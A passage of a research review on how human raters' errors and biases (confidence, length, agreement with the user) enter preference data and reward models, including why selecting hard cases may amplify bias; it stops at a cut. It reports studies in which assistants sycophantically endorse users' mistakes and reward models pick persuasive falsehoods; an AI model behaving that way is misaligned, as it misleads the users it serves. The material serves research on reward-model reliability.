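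The evidence on whether raters who spend more time are more accurate is mixed. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had already filled in. Their total time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy, and they spent an average of 55 seconds on an item whether they got it right or wrong. But a second analysis, which sorted annotators into four groups by time spent, did link more time to higher accuracy. Because people set their own pace, the slow group would include both careful and confused raters, so these results don't show how giving every rater twice as long would affect accuracy.

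Jain and colleagues came closer to an experiment on effort when they offered some raters double pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The offer seemed to slow those raters down. Their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences went from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences that the AI had got wrong, it rose from 61% to 67%, which was just statistically significant. More effort may therefore prevent some errors on the hardest sentences, but a third of the verdicts on them were still wrong.

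### When the reference label is wrong

All these error rates depend on the reference labels being right, which is least safe to assume on hard cases. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that people have relabelled twice. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of the images. Among the images on which all 66 classifiers in one group were marked wrong, it was wrong for 61%. Only 11% of these images were hard in the intended sense, meaning that they had one labelled object, the label was correct, and no classifier could name the object.

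This is much steeper than the rise in the DeepMind study because of how Guo selected the images. A classifier fails when its prediction differs from the label, so a wrong label makes every correct classifier fail. Selecting cases for high loss on labelled data can therefore pick up label errors in a way that selecting them before anyone has labelled them can't.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a way to tell hard cases from mislabelled ones. They fitted a statistical model to the answers of 114 AI models on about 19,000 test questions, including comparisons that developers use to test reward models. A label is suspect if stronger models agree with it less often than weaker ones do, whereas a question is probably hard but correctly labelled if they agree more often. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of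 opinion, compared with 3% of the others. Correctly labelled questions appeared at every level of difficulty, so a case can be very hard and still have a sound label. These figures don't measure how often raters err, because an AI model decided which labels were wrong and many of the bad labels came from automatic rules for building tests.

Bad labels can account for most of the mistakes that models appear to make on a benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked these apparent mistakes by hand. Faults in the benchmark caused at least 75% of them in eight of fourteen benchmarks, and none in two.

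Wrong reference labels in the DeepMind study would exaggerate the overlap between AI and human errors, because the AI and the raters would both be marked wrong for giving the right verdict. They would also exaggerate the rise in human error on the 280 sentences if the trained raters made more mistakes there too. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate, so the distortion is probably small. DeepFact's planted errors largely avoid the problem, because the researchers knew what they had changed.

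### Why an error rate can't show a lean

The DeepMind figures suggest that many of raters' extra errors on hard cases are systematic, whereas random errors would mostly cancel during training. If each rater had an independent 75.1% chance of being right about every sentence, a majority vote of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority was right 80.6% of the time, or 84.7% by the appendix's count. Raters must often have made errors on the same sentences, where extra votes would not have helped. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) found something similar among crowdworkers who sorted user comments. Their accuracy generally fell as agreement fell, but in one phase about 15% of the labels were wrong even when all six workers agreed.

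When most raters make the same error on a sentence, the error is systematic for that sentence. But it gives a reward model a general bias only if such errors correlate with a feature of the answers, such as length. An accuracy score doesn't show whether they do.

Even sorting the errors by direction would not show whether the raters in these studies erred systematically. Jain and colleagues counted tied votes and verdicts of "Unsupported" as "Inaccurate", which pushes some errors towards rejection. In DeepFact, 120 of the 143 claims were false, so the specialists had far more chances to accept a falsehood than to reject a truth. Even if they had rejected every true claim, more than half of their 56 or so errors would have been false claims they accepted. Zhou and colleagues focused on the wrong answers that people accept, but people lean towards acceptance only if they also reject right answers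 less often than they accept wrong ones. Someone who accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones is unreliable but favours neither verdict. To find a bias towards long or confident answers, researchers need to record which answer the raters wrongly preferred and how it differed from the better one.

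## Which way the errors lean: confidence, length and agreement

Researchers can tell a bias from random guessing by moving a feature such as length from the better answer to the worse one. If raters then choose the worse answer more often, the feature is biasing their choices.

Suppose raters pick the better answer 90% of the time when it is the longer one and 80% when it is the shorter one. They are right 85% of the time on average, and length moves their choices by 5 percentage points either way. On harder cases, the average might fall to 50%. If the two figures are then 60% and 40%, the effect of length has doubled to 10 points. If both are 50%, the raters are guessing and length has no effect.

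Most studies of human raters supply only part of this test, and they rarely repeat it at different levels of difficulty.

### Confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how confident answers sounded and counted the errors that raters missed. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or gave no such instruction, as a baseline. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked each answer for several kinds of error. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to provide reference labels.

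| Style of answer | Factual errors, according to the crowd | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd ranked the three styles by error rate in the opposite order to the researchers. Cautious answers had the fewest factual errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd reported the most errors in them. In assertive answers, the crowd reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

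Judging by their percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The crowd's undercount in assertive answers is much too large to be chance. Majority voting did not fix it, since the crowd's figures already combine several raters' verdicts.

If confidence misleads raters mainly where checking takes effort, the effect should grow with difficulty. The results support this only partly. Assertiveness also made raters more likely to miss cases where the model had misrepresented material in the request, which take work to find, and it made no significant difference to judgements of formatting or relevance. But the crowd reported repetition, which is easy to spot, in only 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Hosking and colleagues did not sort the requests by difficulty, so their data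 cannot show whether the effect grows with it.

Raters' general impression of an answer's quality may be influencing their specific judgements. In an earlier experiment, the team showed raters some answers that the model had written for a different request. Raters reported more factual errors in these answers, although being irrelevant does not make an answer less accurate. Complex language, which can sound expert, had no comparable effect. The crowd reported similar error rates for simple and complex answers (5.1% and 4.4%).

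The raters were judging errors, so the experiment does not show how often confidence would change which answer a rater prefers. Assertiveness did correlate with overall quality scores at 0.68, but raters may also perceive good answers as more assertive. Some cautious answers deserved their low scores. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin instead.

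A later paper, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), reports the problem in several languages, not just English. Its annotators, selected for accuracy, matched the consensus on how certain an answer sounded 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language. Confidence is therefore a cue that raters could easily share.

### Length and style

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that people have a consistent but modest preference for longer answers. This is hard to interpret because longer answers can cover more, so they often deserve to win. Even a modest preference can affect aggregate results. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work on crowd votes in which length was a dominant element of style and adjusting for length substantially changed the ranking of models.

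In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to the test described above. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. Practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience preferred the higher-quality document in 67% of comparisons, but that document was also the longer one 99% of the time.

The team then brought back 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent document and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the original had been shorter. For example, a 700-word document paired with a 1,000-word one would become about 1,300 words. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

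Half of that drop, 13.3 points, is the effect of length. The two win rates average 57%, only 7 points above 50%, and those 7 points are the effect of all the other differences between the documents. This assumes that the rewriting changed only length. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer document may also contain more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers had a good reason to prefer it. Because there were so few lawyers, the true effect of length could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 21 points.

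Length moved the lawyers' choices by 15.8 points when the documents were two quality levels apart and by 9.6 points when they were one level apart, so these results do not suggest that length matters more when two answers are closer in quality. The closer pairs also differed less in length, which might explain the smaller effect. However, in the original comparisons, the size of the length difference had little effect on the lawyers' choices. The higher-quality document won 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length difference and 66% in the quarter with the largest.

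Extra words seem to impress people less when the content stays the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. One rewrite expanded a short sentence on the benefits of exercise into a long one about "cardiovascular system functionality". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between the feature and the choice was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and positive for a reward model (0.36).

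The two experiments' results may differ because padding is obvious in a short answer and hard to spot in a long legal document. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, and the two documents typically differed in length by about 600 words. Many lawyers probably skimmed them, and Yang and colleagues suggest that favouring the longer document may have been one shortcut. If so, length would mislead raters most on answers that take a long time to read. To test that, researchers would need to vary both reading time and padding.

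AI judges can be biased towards length and still do well when the longer answer is better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with versions that had filler added and versions that had been cut short. Three judges tended to prefer the versions with filler, but they also picked the complete answer over the shortened one 88–100% of the time. Claude slightly preferred the answers without filler and picked the complete answer 96% of the time.

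Raters preferred lists more strongly than most other features Bharadwaj and colleagues studied. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, a structured answer beat an unstructured one 65.5% of the time, while an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, reward models scored the list higher 89.5% of the time and differed from the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, so the majority must have chosen the list in at least roughly three-quarters of them. The preference for lists may be taste rather than error, since a list can make the same content easier to read.

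*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) provides some evidence on difficulty from clinical cases. The preferred answers were longer but not correspondingly safer. The paper used the length of the case description as a rough measure of complexity. Answers to longer descriptions had far more accuracy and harmlessness failures, but preference and safety were negatively related in both shorter and longer cases. Complex cases could therefore produce more bad labels even if the bias was no stronger.

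### Agreement in ordinary comparisons

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the team examined whether the raters' choices were a cause.

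Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. They coded each feature as +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. They then fitted a logistic regression, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of these features in place of the difference in scores. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

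Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. An authoritative tone was an even better predictor in some versions of the analysis, which fits Hosking and colleagues' findings. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers when everything else was equal.

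Noisy labels may have hidden part of the effect. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF still contradicted the human choice in 26% of pairs. An AI labeller also tended to reject the human choice in the pairs where the reward model did so both before and after that training. Many of these human labels may be careless mistakes, although the two AI systems could also share a bias. If a fifth of all labels were reversed at random, a true preference of 60% for agreeable answers would appear as 56%.

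### Misconceptions at eight levels of difficulty

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers more often when the truth is harder to recognise. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level included "Vaccines are dangerous", and the hardest included the claim that all cells have a nucleus. In each test case, a hypothetical user states one of the misconceptions and asks for comment.

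This definition of difficulty resembles a selection rule because it relies on a model's uncertainty. But Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance of being true. The eight levels were about equal in size, so roughly six of them contained only claims that the model was almost certain were false. Only the top two levels provide much evidence about borderline cases.

For each misconception, a model wrote one answer that corrected the user and explained why, and another that defended the mistake. The researchers told the model to make the second answer subtly deceptive, generated 4,096 versions of it, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They did not describe selecting the corrections this way.

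The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 usually scored the correction above the sycophantic answer when the correction included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction was just a remark such as "I don't think that's right", the sycophantic answer scored higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

Human raters showed a similar trend. Five crowdworkers judged each pair and were not allowed to look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as difficulty rose.

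This is some of the most direct evidence that human errors increase with a model's uncertainty, but it does not show that raters' preference for agreement also increases. The sycophantic answer was always the false one, so every mistake counted as a preference for agreement. Raters guessing at random on the hardest level would have chosen the sycophantic answer 50% of the time. To separate guessing from bias, the researchers would also have needed pairs in which the user was right and the false answer contradicted the user.

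The crowdworkers were also judging answers to someone else's mistake, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether people can resist a persuasive falsehood. This matters for training, because a model that learns to maximise its score may produce persuasive falsehoods too. But ordinary pairs of answers will contain fewer arguments optimised to deceive.

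Some of the apparent errors may not have been errors. Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of the claims could be true, and the hardest level included debatable ones such as "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease".

### What the reward model selected

Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to see how these preferences would affect a model's answers. In this method, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. They compared Claude 2's reward model with a "non-sycophantic" version, the same reward model with an added request for truthful answers.

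In the first test, a model trained only to be helpful wrote up to 32 answers per prompt. Using the standard reward model to choose among them made the answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The chosen answers were still consistently more sycophantic than those chosen by the non-sycophantic version of the reward model. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to praise arguments they liked. It was already sycophantic before this stage, so human comparisons were not the only cause.

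In the second test, the team told the model to write sycophantic answers and generated 4,096 for each misconception. On the hardest level, the standard reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which always picked a truthful answer if there was one, would have selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. A truthful answer was therefore available for about three-quarters of the misconceptions, and the reward model selected one in only about a third of those cases.

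These results reflect more than human bias, because Claude 2's reward model learned helpfulness from people but harmlessness from AI judgements. It may also have made mistakes that its human raters would not have made.

### Meta's comparison of three datasets

Agreement is often right, and a preference for it is only a problem when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), therefore assessed the user's claims as well as the answers. An AI grader labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types, and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement.

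The team applied the grader to three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes by website users on answers to their own questions) and Community Alignment (choices made by annotators in five countries). The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
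|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was modest, and it was often largest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They also counted answers that agreed with the user when a challenge was warranted. Preferred answers did this more often than rejected ones, but only by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

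These gaps are small partly because the two answers rarely differed in this way. In HH-RLHF, exactly one of the two answers agreed inappropriately in about 15% of comparisons. In such comparisons, raters chose the inappropriate answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

Meta's totals also include answers that wrongly challenged a user who was right, so they allow a rough version of the test that Sharma and colleagues' misconceptions could not provide. Chatbot Arena voters chose the other answer 74% of the time when only one answer wrongly challenged the user, but 45% of the time when only one wrongly agreed. The figures were 59% and 42% for HH-RLHF, and 61% and 50% for Community Alignment. If raters made only random errors, we would not expect them to do worse when the mistake was agreement, so this pattern suggests a real lean toward agreement.

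This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment's because the answers also differed in other ways, possibly including length. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of Gemini models, found that AI judges tended to give longer answers higher sycophancy scores. The correlation was weak overall (0.18) but exceeded 0.5 for two types of prompt. Some of the apparent preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for length, or the reverse.

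AI grading adds further uncertainty. Meta's grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items, but on the preference data it agreed only moderately with two other AI graders about which answers were inappropriate (kappas of 0.39 and 0.52). With all three graders, preferred answers were still more agreeable on average in every dataset.

Some differences between the datasets, such as the much larger gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, may come from the raters' relationship to the user. Chatbot Arena voters are the users themselves, so an answer that endorses their moral position also flatters them. Raters in HH-RLHF only imagined that they had written the request. The difference between the two gaps is uncertain, however, because the study reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category that small would have a margin of error of about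 13 points.

Flattery aimed at someone else seems to have little effect on human raters. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, the sycophantic version added praise for the user's question and enthusiastic agreement. Human raters, who were not the users being praised, chose that version about 50% of the time, whereas AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

Meta did not measure difficulty, but contested factual claims are probably harder to judge than valid ones. The gap was smaller for contested claims in all three datasets. Raters have a good reason to prefer agreement when a claim is valid, so the smaller gap does not mean that agreement influenced them less on contested claims. The gap did not change consistently with the stakes of a conversation. From low to high stakes, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A developer therefore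 cannot assume that a bias measured in one group of raters will grow in the same kinds of cases for another group.

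## Why a fixed bias reverses most labels near a tie

A bias of constant size has its largest effect on close comparisons, because even a small bias can change which option wins when the two are nearly tied. It is still unclear whether raters also become more biased as cases get harder.

### A style bonus of half a point

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by d points on the Bradley-Terry scale, but B has a style that raters like, such as a confident tone. If that style is worth b points to a rater, the rater picks A with probability

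P(A preferred to B) = logistic(d − b)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with b subtracted from A's lead. The table sets b at 0.5.

| A's lead in quality (d) | Chance that a rater picks A, no bias | Chance that a rater picks A, with bias | Chance that a majority of five picks A, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 42.6% | 36% |

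The bias lowers the share of raters who pick A by about 3 percentage points when A's lead is large and by about 12 when it is small. When the lead is smaller than the style bonus, most raters pick the worse answer.

A small bias b against A lowers A's chance of winning, p, by roughly b × p × (1 − p). Since p × (1 − p) also measures the information in a verdict, a fixed bias changes the most verdicts in the comparisons that look most informative.

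Labels reverse only when the worse answer has the appealing style. If A has it, A's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.7 and raters pick A 66.8% of the time. In a batch where the better answer has the style half the time, raters would be right in 54.7% of comparisons, almost the same as the 55.0% without bias. But the answer with the appealing style would win 62% of the time.

The same arithmetic can make a constant bias look larger on close cases. Moving the style from the worse answer to the better one changes A's share by 24 points when the lead is 0.2, but by only 5 points when it is 3. Researchers who report effects in percentage points should convert them to the Bradley-Terry scale before concluding that raters are more biased on hard cases.

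Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang fit human votes with a formula of this kind in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They add style terms, such as the difference in length, to the difference in strength between two models. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient is 0.24 for answer length and 0.03 for headings. These coefficients apply to rescaled features, so they don't show whether a bonus of 0.5 is typical.

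### Why more votes can make the label worse

When A leads by 0.2, a majority vote of five biased raters picks A less often than a single biased rater does, and a majority vote of 101 picks it less than 7% of the time. Without the bias, going from one vote to five would raise A's chance of being picked from 55% to 59%.

*Jury theorems* describes a version of Condorcet's theorem in which voters share circumstances that usually help them but sometimes mislead them. Given those circumstances, the voters err independently. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases where the circumstances help, plus half the share where they make no difference. Suppose a bias misleads most raters on 5% of random comparisons and 40% of selected ones, and most raters are right on the rest. A very large panel would then be right on 95% of the random comparisons but only 60% of the selected ones.

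Keeping raters apart does not solve this, because they still read the same confident answer. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that shared evidence breaks Condorcet's assumption of independence.

Researchers have measured the cost of shared errors most precisely for AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, choose between pairs of answers with known labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was ρ = 0.21. They estimated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of evidence with the formula

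effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

which gives about 3.5 for these ten. However many judges a developer adds, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is just under five here.

Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 comparisons, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 98% of the time, but it was right 93% of the time. On 300 safety comparisons, the majority was right 68% of the time, slightly below the judges' average of 71%. Wrong reference labels could account for some of the shared errors.

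*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss, and the best single judge in that study beat the panel. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking five votes instead of one from a small model raised its accuracy on one test from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### What a biased reward model is unsure about

A reward model that already scores quality correctly and gives style no weight will score two equally good answers the same, even if one sounds much more confident. If a selection rule sends these tied pairs to raters who pick the confident answer 62% of the time, each label provides more than three times as much information about the raters' style bonus as a label on a pair with a 3-point lead in quality, so the reward model learns the bonus quickly.

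After that, the reward model's score gap becomes d − b, which is zero when A leads by 0.5 in quality and B has the appealing style. A smallest-margin rule will therefore select pairs in which one response's more appealing style cancels the other's higher quality, along with pairs that are equal in both.

The raters share the reward model's bias, so they split evenly on the cancelled pairs, as the model predicts. Half the labels push A's score up with a strength of 0.5 and half push it down with the same strength, so on average the scores don't change. An unbiased evaluator would pick A 62% of the time. Those labels would push A's score up by a net 0.12 per comparison and start to remove the style bonus. The original raters can only confirm what they taught the model, which is that an appealing style makes up for half a point of quality.

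A developer could easily mistake that even split for a matter of taste or a sign that the two answers are equally good. More votes from the same raters will still split close to 50–50.

If all the members of an ensemble have learned the same bonus, they will agree about these pairs, so a rule that selects pairs by disagreement will skip them. Even an unbiased evaluator could not correct the error then, because the evaluator would never be shown the pairs.

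Selecting near-ties also misses the most serious mistakes. Suppose A is better by 1 point, but the reward model's bias gives B 3 extra points for style. The model then gives A only a 12% chance of being preferred, whereas an unbiased evaluator would pick A 73% of the time. A rule that selects undecided cases will skip this pair because the model gives the wrong answer an 88% chance. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found this pattern for length. When reward models strongly favored the response that humans had rejected, that response was overwhelmingly the longer one.

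### When selection changes what the reward model learns

If the bias is constant, the choice of pairs affects how fast the reward model learns the bias but not what it eventually learns. A bonus of 0.5 correctly predicts the raters' verdicts whether the lead is 3 or 0.2, so a reward model that can represent quality and style separately will learn the same bonus from any sufficiently varied mixture of pairs.

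Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general form of this result. They consider a model that is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true probability of every label. Ordinary training on an unrepresentative set of cases then still finds the best predictor for the cases that matter. With n labels, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to

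Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information per label in the training cases and the target cases, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the style bonus is the only unknown, this is simply the ratio of the two amounts of information, divided by n. A label on a tied pair provides 0.235 units about the bonus, and one on a pair with a 3-point lead provides 0.070. If the target cases were all of the second kind, about 3,000 labels on ties would be as useful as 10,000 on the target cases themselves.

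The theorem's "best predictor" is the one that best predicts the raters, including their bias, so the theorem does not guarantee an unbiased reward model. When the budget is small, a reward model that starts with no style bonus and trains only briefly may also learn more of the raters' bias from hard cases than from the same number of random ones. That would count as amplification, although the difference would disappear with enough labels and training.

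The selected pairs also need to vary. Suppose that in every pair in a batch, one response leads by 0.5 in quality and the other leads by 1 in style, and the two differences cancel. A reward model that gives quality a weight of 1 and style a weight of 0.5 predicts an even split, but so does one with weights of 2 and 1. The labels determine the ratio of the weights but not their size.

Selection can permanently change the result if raters rely more on style when they find a case hard. Suppose B has an appealing style in every pair, and raters add 0.2 points for it on easy pairs, where A leads by 2 in quality, and 1 point on hard pairs, where A leads by 0.2. The reward model already scores quality correctly, but it can learn only one style bonus for all cases.

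In a random sample with 20% hard pairs, the best-fitting bonus is 0.44. In a selected batch with 80% hard pairs, it is 0.88. The reward model trained on the selected batch applies the larger bonus to every pair, so on easy pairs it gives A a 75% chance, although the raters pick A 86% of the time. Selection has made the model more biased on easy pairs than the raters are, and more labels of the same kind will not correct this.

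Selection also matters when a single score for each answer cannot capture how raters disagree. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if the Bradley-Terry formula cannot reproduce people's preferences, the best-fitting reward model depends on which answers the developer samples for comparison. In one of its examples, three people each rank three answers consistently, but two prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first.

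If a developer asks people to compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same score. If the developer asks them to compare only the first answer with the second and the second with the third, the fit puts the first answer 1.39 points above the third. It then predicts that people will prefer the first to the third 80% of the time, when only a third do.

Misspecification can reverse a bias instead of increasing it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in two groups. The raters' preferences lean towards one group, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rank that group lower on average.

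Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain why the direction can differ. They separate the error of the best model that the chosen form allows from the further error caused by training on limited, selected data. If the best available model is 0.3 too high on some case and training on the selected data raises its output by another 0.2, the squared error is 0.25. If training lowers the output by 0.2, the squared error is 0.01. The difference comes entirely from whether the two errors have the same sign. But Tang and colleagues measure error against the process that produced the labels, so a selection that reduces this error could still reproduce the raters' bias.

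A large neural network might avoid the problem of a single bonus by learning that style matters on hard cases and hardly at all on easy ones. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) supports this possibility. It finds that the bias from selecting training data can hurt simple models such as linear regression but help neural networks, where each example mostly affects predictions for similar cases.

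But surface features such as length appear in every kind of case, so their effects may extend beyond near-ties. *A Long Way to Go* suggests that a small set of easy examples can lead a reward model to rely on length much more widely. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), researchers reweighted the training pairs and retrained a reward model to make it rely less on surface features. Changing the mix of training cases can therefore change what a real reward model learns, at least with a finite dataset.

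### How selection unbalances errors that had cancelled

Errors that cancel over the whole pool may not cancel in a selected batch. An identity from Du and colleagues gives the size of this effect in terms of the average of error × X, where the error is the evaluator's probability of picking A minus the target population's, and X is the difference between the two answers on some feature. This average measures how far the labels push the reward model's weight for that feature away from its correct value.

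To find this average for a selected set, multiply each comparison in the pool by w, the number of times as common it is in the selected set as in the pool. Splitting w into 1 + (w − 1) gives

selected average = pool average + pool average of [(w − 1) × error × X]

The last term is the effect of selection. It is zero if selection leaves the mixture of cases unchanged or if the changes cancel out.

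Suppose half the pairs are hard and half are easy, and answer A is always one unit longer than answer B. On the hard pairs the two answers are equally good, so the target population picks A 50% of the time. On the easy pairs A is better, and the target population picks it 70% of the time. An evaluator who barely notices the difference in quality picks A 60% of the time on both. The evaluator's errors are +0.1 on hard pairs and −0.1 on easy ones, so they average to zero.

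Now suppose a selection rule produces a batch with 80% hard pairs. Hard pairs are 1.6 times as common as before, and easy pairs are 0.4 times as common. The selection term is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) × (−0.1) = 0.06

If the reward model already scores quality correctly and training adjusts only a bonus for length, training on the full pool produces a bonus of zero. Training on the selected batch produces a bonus of about 0.25 points, although the evaluator has not changed and each label is as likely to be wrong as before.

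Over the whole pool, this evaluator is perfectly calibrated, because it and the target population both pick A 60% of the time. In the selected batch, the target population would pick A only 54% of the time. A developer who tests evaluators on a random sample and then uses them on hard cases could therefore miss the whole error. Du and colleagues add that calibration does not guarantee a zero average even in the original pool, because errors that cancel overall may still correlate with a feature.

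The identity is consistent with the earlier result that selection does not change a constant bias. With a style bonus of 0.5, the average error rises from 0.028 at a lead of 3 to 0.124 at a lead of 0.2. The information in the labels, averaged over the range between the unbiased and biased scores, also rises, from 0.057 to 0.249. The effect on the reward model is the error divided by this information, so it is 0.5 in both cases. When errors have opposite signs on hard and easy cases, the changes in error and information no longer offset each other.

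### Where the assumptions may fail

The assumption of a constant bonus is the most doubtful. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), people chose the best answer from a list, and their preference for certain positions grew stronger when they could see more answers. If borderline comparisons overload raters similarly, the style bonus will be larger in them and selection will amplify it. But raters who give up and click at random would lower the learned bonus.

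The formula also applies only when raters must name a winner. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two AI judges that gave two sets of answers almost the same scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. The judges still picked winners when they had to, but on questions with almost no score difference, they often picked a different winner when they judged the pair again. Unstable verdicts suggest random error more than a shared bias. If raters could declare a tie, some weak preferences for style would never become labels, though raters who thought the confident answer was better would still choose it.

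Calling b a bias assumes that the style has no value of its own, which is not always true of length. Li and colleagues give the example of explaining the reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Removing the whole length bonus could then make the reward model worse.

Finally, d is the lead that raters can see. If they cannot check a claim, they may see no difference between an accurate answer and a confident mistake. A style bonus of 0.5 for the mistake would then leave the accurate answer with 38% of their votes, even if experts with time to check would choose it 95% of the time. So a comparison that looks like a tie to raters may be one where the right answer matters a great deal.

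## What experiments with selected hard cases show

To show that selecting hard cases amplifies a bias, an experiment would need human raters with a known bias to label two equally large batches of items, one chosen for difficulty and one at random. No published experiment appears to do this. The closest ones simulate the errors, use AI judges instead of people, or test the trained model without measuring bias. Their results depend heavily on the selection rule. Some rules do much better than random selection, while others do worse than adding no new labels.

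### Simulated errors near the boundary

A rule that selects hard cases can harm a model in two ways. It may collect more wrong labels than random selection would, or the wrong labels may do more harm because they fall near the decision boundary, where the model's prediction switches from one class to the other. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, calls these effects exposure and location and tests them separately. A developer can pay for second opinions on hard cases if the problem is exposure, but if it is location, the selection rule itself is at fault.

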